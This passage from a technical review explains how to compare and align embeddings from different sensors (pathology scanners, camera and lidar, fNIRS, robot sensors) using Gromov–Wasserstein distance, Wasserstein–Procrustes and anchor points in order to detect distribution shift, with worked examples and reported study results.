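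A correction can lower the average distance while increasing it for some regions. For a new scanner with Prost40M, the linear map gave the lowest average distance but noticeably increased the distance for 20% of regions, compared with 3% for the slide-based method. Hou and Huang also warn that a smaller distance doesn't prove that the correction preserved the biology. They had no diagnoses to check this, and rescanning a finished slide doesn't test differences in staining.

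### Training an encoder to ignore the device

Paired images can also be used to train the encoder so that the sensor effect is small from the start. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* does this with tissue stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven devices. In each training step, the encoder receives images of 900 locations under two combinations of stain and scanner. For each image from one combination, it has to find the same location among the 900 images from the other. Because those 900 images all share one stain and one scanner, recognizing the device doesn't help the encoder find the match.

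The paper tested seven encoders on combinations that included at least one stain or scanner left out of training. When only the scanner changed, the encoders found the same location among 256 candidates 75–98% of the time before the extra training and at least 99% of the time afterwards. When the stain changed, the rate rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The test used the same tissue locations as the training, so it shows that the encoders can handle new devices but doesn't show whether they can handle new tissue.

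Scores on PathoROB rose for every encoder, to between 0.84 and 0.91. The paper used that benchmark to decide when to stop training, which biases these scores upward. Average performance also improved for all seven encoders in predicting gene activity and in classifying whole slides, which is better evidence because neither task influenced the training. However, predicted probabilities became less well calibrated for several encoders.

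*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli et al., 2025) had earlier used matched scans in a similar way while training for one particular task. Other methods don't need pairs. Ramos and colleagues found that altering images more heavily during training made an encoder like CLIP retain less information about the camera. For satellites, *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025) includes a training objective that encourages the encoder to give the same embedding when some input data are missing.

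*HERO* (2026) points out that current robustness tests in pathology use small tiles, while doctors need reliable predictions for whole slides across institutions.

An encoder that is insensitive to blur, noise and colour casts may also prevent a monitor from detecting that a scanner is going out of focus. To detect such faults, an operator can regularly scan the same test slide and compare the scans using the original encoder. Any change beyond normal scan-to-scan variation must come from the device or from the slide ageing.

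## Sensors with separate embedding spaces

A self-driving car may carry both a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The two sensors usually need different encoders, so their embeddings share no coordinates. An operator therefore can't compute an ordinary distance between last year's camera embeddings and this year's lidar embeddings. Even with a usable distance, the operator would still have to separate the effect of the sensor from a change in content.

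### The missing cost matrix

Ordinary optimal transport needs a cost matrix. If the camera encoder outputs 768 numbers and the lidar encoder outputs 256, subtracting one embedding from the other to get the distances for that matrix is impossible. Giving both encoders the same number of outputs doesn't help, because the fifth number from one doesn't correspond to the fifth from the other. *Sliced Gromov-Wasserstein* (2019) points out that Euclidean distance fails as a cost whenever the features of two spaces don't correspond. The scales can differ too, so similar inputs might be 0.1 apart in one space and 50 apart in the other.

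Kernel tests have the same problem, since computing MMD requires the similarity between reference and current points. If both sets of embeddings have the same dimension, a classifier could separate them, but probably only because they came from different encoders.

The problem arises even when both encoders process the same kind of data. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) embedded batches of 8,192 texts with pairs of text encoders that all output 768 numbers. For each text, they ranked the second encoder's embeddings by cosine similarity to the first encoder's embedding of that text. For most pairs, the right text ranked about 4,100th on average, which is no better than guessing. The exceptions were pairs among three encoders built on the same network, BERT. For these pairs, the right text almost always ranked first, probably because the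 encoders had kept much of BERT's coordinate system.

### The Gromov–Wasserstein distance

The Gromov–Wasserstein distance avoids the missing costs by comparing distances within each sample. Let Dᵢᵢ′ be the distance between reference points i and i′, and Eⱼⱼ′ the distance between current points j and j′. If a plan matches i with j and i′ with j′, those two distances should be similar. The distance is therefore

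GW = √(min Σ (Dᵢᵢ′ − Eⱼⱼ′)² Pᵢⱼ Pᵢ′ⱼ′),

where the sum runs over all i, i′, j and j′, and the minimum over the same valid transport plans P as before.

Suppose the camera embeddings form three tight clusters of equal size. Pedestrians and cyclists are 3 apart, cyclists and cars are 4 apart, and pedestrians and cars are 5 apart. The lidar embeddings form three unlabelled clusters with the same distances between them. The table gives the sum for each way of matching the clusters one to one.

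| Camera pedestrians go to | Camera cyclists go to | Camera cars go to | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrians | cyclists | cars | 0 |
| cyclists | pedestrians | cars | 0.44 |
| cars | cyclists | pedestrians | 0.44 |
| cyclists | cars | pedestrians | 1.33 |
| cars | pedestrians | cyclists | 1.33 |
| pedestrians | cars | cyclists | 1.78 |

In the second row, the sides of length 3 still match, but the side of length 4 matches the side of length 5, and the 5 matches the 4. Each of these two mismatches counts once in each direction and contributes 1² × 1/3 × 1/3 each time, so the sum is 4/9. Only the correct matching gives zero, so the plan identifies the lidar clusters without labels.

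If all three sides had length 4, every row would give zero. An equilateral triangle fits onto itself in six ways, and internal distances alone cannot determine which is right.

Rioux, Marks and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discrete Gromov-Wasserstein Duality* that the distance is zero exactly when some distance-preserving map carries one distribution onto the other. The distance also satisfies the triangle inequality.

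### A quadratic problem

In ordinary transport, the total cost is linear in the plan, but here it contains products of the plan's entries, so the problem is quadratic and, in general, not convex.

Two points in each space are enough to show this. If the two points in each space are 1 apart, there are two optimal plans, both with an objective value of zero. One matches the points in order and the other swaps them. Their average puts a quarter of the mass on each of the four pairings and has an objective value of 1/2. In a linear program, the average of two optimal plans would also be optimal.

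Im, Liu and Hong (2026), in *Shape-of-You*, use a version of the distance to match parts of similar objects in different photographs. They note that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Standard solvers are only certain to reach a plan that small adjustments don't readily improve, even if a very different plan is much better. The usual approach solves a series of ordinary transport problems:

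1. Start from some plan P, such as one that spreads the mass evenly.
2. For every i and j, compute Cᵢⱼ = Σ (Dᵢᵢ′ − Eⱼⱼ′)² Pᵢ′ⱼ′, the mismatch from sending i to j while the other points follow P.
3. Use these numbers as a cost matrix, and find a new plan with Sinkhorn's algorithm.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the plan stops changing.

In the two-point example, starting from the even plan makes every Cᵢⱼ equal to 1/2. Sinkhorn's algorithm then returns the same even plan, so the solver never finds either perfect plan. Trying several starting plans reduces this risk but multiplies the computation.

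With 1,000 points in each sample, computing the sum in step 2 term by term would take about a trillion operations. Expanding the square reduces this to about n²m + nm², or two billion. One pass of Sinkhorn's algorithm takes about a million.

*Gromov-Wasserstein Distance based Object Matching* (2020) uses a lower bound on the Gromov-Wasserstein distance that takes much less computation. It lists all the pairwise distances within each sample and computes the ordinary Wasserstein distance between the two lists. This only requires sorting, but it gives no transport plan and can miss differences that the full distance would detect.

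Large samples may also be necessary. According to Rioux and colleagues, the known error bounds for points in d dimensions shrink as slowly as n^(−2/d) when d is greater than 4. As with W1, the bounds can use the intrinsic dimension instead of the number of coordinates.

### Wasserstein–Procrustes

Another approach is to rotate one space onto the other and then use ordinary transport. Wasserstein–Procrustes looks for a rotation W (reflections also count) and a plan P that together

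minimise Σ Pᵢⱼ |Wxᵢ − yⱼ|²

If the two spaces have different numbers of coordinates, W places the smaller one inside the larger without changing any lengths. The method alternates between two problems that are easy separately:

1. Keep W fixed and find the cheapest plan from the rotated reference points to the current ones.
2. Keep P fixed and find the best rotation. Add up Pᵢⱼ yⱼxᵢᵀ over all pairs, factor the resulting matrix as UΣVᵀ (its singular value decomposition), and set W = UVᵀ.
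3. Repeat until neither changes.

Neither step can increase the total, but the method can still stop at a poor answer. Suppose the reference points are the corners of a wide rectangle, (±2, ±1), and the current points are the corners of a tall one, (±1, ±2). A quarter turn would align them exactly. If the method starts with no rotation, step 1 matches corners in the same quadrant, such as (2, 1) with (1, 2). The best rotation for that matching is no rotation, so the method stops with every point √2 away from its match.

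*On the Wasserstein alignment problem* (Pal, Sen and Wong, 2025) describes the same weakness in a related method for aligning three-dimensional shapes. The method often converges to a poor answer from a poor starting point. The paper proves that a linear program can solve the alignment problem but leaves a large-scale version to later work.

### Changes that leave internal distances the same

Moving, rotating or reflecting a whole cloud of embeddings doesn't change the distances within it, so Gromov–Wasserstein can't detect these shifts. If a real change in traffic moves every lidar embedding by the same vector, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance stays the same.

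The Gromov–Wasserstein distance can also miss a change in class proportions. Suppose healthy and sick patients form two clusters 10 apart in both spaces, and the share of healthy patients is 70% in the reference sample and 30% in the current one. Matching healthy patients with sick ones preserves every distance, so the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is zero. In a shared space, W1 would be 4. If the current sample were 50% healthy, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance would be 5.7, but matching healthy patients with healthy ones would be no better than matching them with sick ones. As the share of healthy patients falls from 70% to 30%, the distance rises at first and then returns to zero.

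A change in spread can go undetected in the same way. *Entropic Gromov-Wasserstein between Gaussian Distributions* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2022) studies a version of Gromov-Wasserstein that compares inner products instead of distances. For normal distributions centred on zero, it depends only on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrices, which are the variances along each distribution's own principal axes. If a change in content swaps variances of 4 and 1 between two coordinates, this version is zero without smoothing, while W2 in a shared space would be about 1.4.

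### The case for alignment without pairs

Real data may be less symmetrical than these examples. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which separately trained models converge on a shared geometry as the models and their training sets grow, even if one learns from images and the other from text. This is plausible because both kinds of data describe the same world, in which a dog resembles a wolf more than a lorry. If the distances between many concepts are nearly the same in both spaces, there may be only one way to match the spaces, as with the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5.

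*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a review, argues that successful alignment without labelled matches is evidence of structure already present in the data. It adds that alignment with a simple linear map is stronger evidence than alignment with a flexible one, because a flexible map could create the agreement itself.

Jha and colleagues make the stronger claim that, when networks share a training objective and type of data, a translation between their embeddings can be learned without paired examples. They trained their method, vec2vec, on a million passages for each encoder, with no passage in both sets. It learns to produce translations that a classifier can't distinguish from the target encoder's own embeddings, to preserve similarities between passages, and to recover the original embedding after translating it to the other space and back.

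On new passages from the same collection, 82% to 100% of translated embeddings were closest to the right one among 8,192 candidates, depending on the encoders. On medical records, accuracy fell to 1% for one pair of encoders but stayed at 100% for another.

Jha and colleagues reported the best of several training runs because the training is unstable, but an operator without pairs can't tell which run is best. *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) tested vec2vec on the same text collection and averaged over runs. The average share of candidates that lay closer than the right match was 0.41, where 0 is perfect alignment and 0.5 is guessing.

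Their own method, GeoWarP, is a form of Wasserstein–Procrustes that looks for a good start:

1. Divide a random batch from each space into 30 clusters.
2. Match the cluster centres so that the similarities between centres agree as closely as possible. This is a small Gromov–Wasserstein problem.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with 30 random batches and average the results.
4. Use the average to match individual points, then alternate between rotating and matching for 100 rounds.

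The table gives its average error on the same scale. None of these runs used paired readings.

| Embeddings aligned | Error |
|---|---|
| The same kind of text, two encoders | 0.0000 |
| Brain scans from two people | 0.033 |
| Gene activity and DNA accessibility in cells | 0.089 |
| Photographs and captions from one collection | 0.154 |
| Photographs and captions from different collections | 0.236 |

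According to Schnaus and colleagues, random starts give little indication of which points match. Their idea of starting from clusters comes from mini-vec2vec, an earlier method that had an average error of 0.223 on photographs and captions from one collection. They changed how step 2 matches the cluster centres, and their tests showed that the quality of this matching matters more than any other choice in the algorithm.

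GeoWarP aligns photographs with captions only coarsely. Its error of 0.154 means that, among 5,000 captions, about 770 wrong ones are closer to a photograph than the right one. CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs, has an error of 0.0006, or about three captions. GeoWarP could still classify CIFAR-10 photographs by class name with 47% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

GeoWarP worked best when the two spaces had similar geometry, but the usual measures of that similarity need paired samples. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reliably tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to align. An operator could therefore get a rotation from GeoWarP without being able to tell whether it is right.

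### The case for pairs and anchors

If two matchings preserve the internal distances equally well, neither a better algorithm nor more unpaired data from the same distributions can show which is right, but a few known matches can. In the equilateral triangle, one known match reduces the six possible matchings to two, and a second leaves only one. Maiorca (2026) bases his thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, on the principle that known correspondences break the symmetry between coordinate systems that are arbitrary products of training.

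Known matches also make it possible to compute the missing cost matrix. One method in Maiorca's thesis uses a few objects that both sensors have recorded, called anchors, and replaces each embedding with a list of its angular similarities to them. Embeddings from both sensors then share the same coordinates, because the third number in every list is the similarity to the third anchor. W1, MMD and classifiers all work on these lists.

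Distances to the anchors also work. With one healthy patient as an anchor, the reference sample in the earlier example has 70% of its points at distance 0 and 30% at distance 10, while the current sample has 30% at 0 and 70% at 10. W1 between these two distributions of distances is 4, so a single anchor is enough to detect the change that Gromov–Wasserstein missed.

Im and colleagues use anchors to make their quadratic matching problem linear. They set the cost of matching point i with point j to the average difference between i's distance to each anchor and j's distance to the paired anchor. Their 64 anchor pairs are confident guesses, made by comparing image features in a shared space, rather than known matches. Adding the distances raised matching accuracy by 2.3 to 7.0 percentage points across object categories. Separate sensor encoders have no shared features from which to guess pairs,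 so they would need known ones.

Experiments with alternatives to vec2vec also support using paired data. Jha and colleagues gave several transport solvers the easier task of matching two encoders' embeddings of exactly the same texts. When the encoders were built on different networks, Gromov–Wasserstein did best, but the correct text's average rank was still between 2,664th and 3,888th out of 8,192, compared with 4,096th for random guessing. The solvers failed to match individual texts, but this doesn't show that the spaces lacked a shared geometry, because vec2vec aligned the same encoders.

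The two approaches can work together. In one experiment with photographs and captions, Schnaus and colleagues gave GeoWarP and rival methods up to 20 pairs, and GeoWarP's error was 14 to 28 times lower than the best rival's. Most rivals needed 100 to 500 pairs to match GeoWarP's result with none. Shared geometry therefore greatly reduces the number of pairs an alignment needs. For monitoring, a few extra pairs are worth collecting just to check whether the alignment is right.

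### Brain recordings across sessions and people

Sensors can have separate spaces because some of their channels fail. *Domain Adaptation for Robust Workload Level Alignment Between Sessions and Subjects* (Lyu, Pham and colleagues, 2020) used fNIRS, which shines near-infrared light into the head to measure blood oxygen in the brain. Six people each did a memory task at four levels of difficulty in four sessions. The headset had 20 channels, but the number left after removing noisy ones varied between sessions.

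Lyu and colleagues cut each recording into segments of about eight seconds and computed distances between segments in the same session from their channel averages and covariances. They then used Gromov–Wasserstein to match a session with known difficulty levels to one without, and gave each unlabelled segment the level of the labelled segment that sent it the most mass. To match different people, they used a variant that first combines a person's labelled sessions into one. The method needs labels for one side of the match but no paired segments.

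| Method | Another session, same person | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| Gromov–Wasserstein or its variant | 68% | 55% |
| Recurrent network | 58% | 44% |
| Convolutional network | 56% | 44% |
| Support vector machine | 29% | 37% |

Random guessing would give 25% accuracy. The other classifiers were not adapted to the new session or person, so the comparison shows that adaptation helps but not that Gromov–Wasserstein is the best way to adapt. Each level also took up the same amount of time in every session, which suits a method that must move all the mass.

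Average accuracy between sessions ranged from 54% for one person to 77% for another. Excluding one person with very noisy recordings raised accuracy between people from 55% to 64%. When Lyu and colleagues only had to separate the two easier levels from the two harder ones, accuracy rose to 98% between sessions and 88% between people.

### UniOMA and robot sensors

Zu, Hoogendoorn and colleagues (2026), in *UniOMA*, train encoders for several robot sensors so that they share one space from the start. They do use paired readings, recorded at the same moment or from the same object. A contrastive loss pulls the embeddings of matching readings together and pushes others apart. UniOMA adds a Gromov–Wasserstein term, which works as follows:

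1. For each sensor, measure the similarity between every two readings in a training batch.
2. Find a pattern of similarities that lies as close as possible to all the sensors' patterns in Gromov–Wasserstein distance.
3. Penalise each encoder when the similarities between its embeddings differ from that common pattern.

In a test on a real robot arm, the system had to locate the end of the arm from camera images, motion sensors and joint angles. Adding the term to a standard contrastive loss reduced the average error from 6.3 cm to 4.0 cm. A formula based on the arm's known dimensions and joint angles had an error of 4.2 cm.

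Other results were mixed. With one contrastive loss, the score for finding an object's sound from its image rose from 0.13 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. With another, the score for finding an object's touch recording from its image fell from 0.21 to 0.15. All methods predicted whether the arm was touching an object with 93.5% to 94.7% accuracy. The extra term made each round of training 59% to 82% longer with four to seven sensors.

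UniOMA therefore provides no evidence for alignment without pairs. The Gromov–Wasserstein term improves an alignment that the pairs already make possible.

### Detecting a shift after alignment

All these studies measure whether an alignment finds the right match or helps with a task such as classification or robot control. For monitoring, the distance left after alignment must be larger when the content has changed than when it hasn't. Good alignment doesn't guarantee this, because fitting the alignment reduces that same distance.

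In the rectangle example, the quarter turn might be an arbitrary difference between encoders, or the content might really have changed from varying mostly along one axis to varying mostly along the other. Wasserstein–Procrustes can remove the difference in either case. The conflict is more direct with vec2vec, because part of its training amounts to a classifier two-sample test between translated and target embeddings, and the translator learns to make that test fail to distinguish them.

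A limited search found no study that aligned separately trained sensor encoders and then reported detection and false-alarm rates for distribution shift. The closest work tests whether two distributions are the same up to a distance-preserving map. Rioux and colleagues do this for random graphs in *Limit Laws for Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment with Applications to Testing Graph Isomorphisms* (2024).

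That is the wrong null hypothesis for sensors. Two encoders almost never preserve distances exactly, so with enough data the test would raise an alarm even if both sensors recorded the same scenes. It would also miss the change from 70% to 30% healthy patients.

An ordinary permutation test doesn't solve the problem either. Before alignment, shuffling would mix embeddings that have no common coordinates. After alignment, small errors can still reveal which encoder produced each point, so the points aren't exchangeable even without a shift. A safer procedure fits the alignment only once:

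1. Collect normal data from both sensors, with as many paired readings as possible.
2. Fit the alignment on some of the data and then keep it fixed.
3. Apply it to other normal stretches and use their distances to set the alarm threshold.
4. Apply the same alignment to later data without fitting it again.

This prevents the alignment from absorbing later shifts. The alignment can still absorb a difference in content already present in step 1, unless it is fitted only on pairs, in which both sensors recorded the same thing.

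Once the new sensor has its own reference sample, alignment helps mainly when the old sensor's sample covers conditions the new sensor hasn't recorded yet, such as winter.

A camera and a lidar on the same car continuously produce paired readings, so an operator could fit a map that predicts the lidar embedding from the camera embedding and monitor its errors. If the traffic changes, both embeddings change and the predictions may stay accurate, whereas dirt on the lidar should make them worse. But the predictions can also get worse because the new traffic is unlike anything in the pairs used to fit the map, so someone would still have to inspect the recordings to find the cause.
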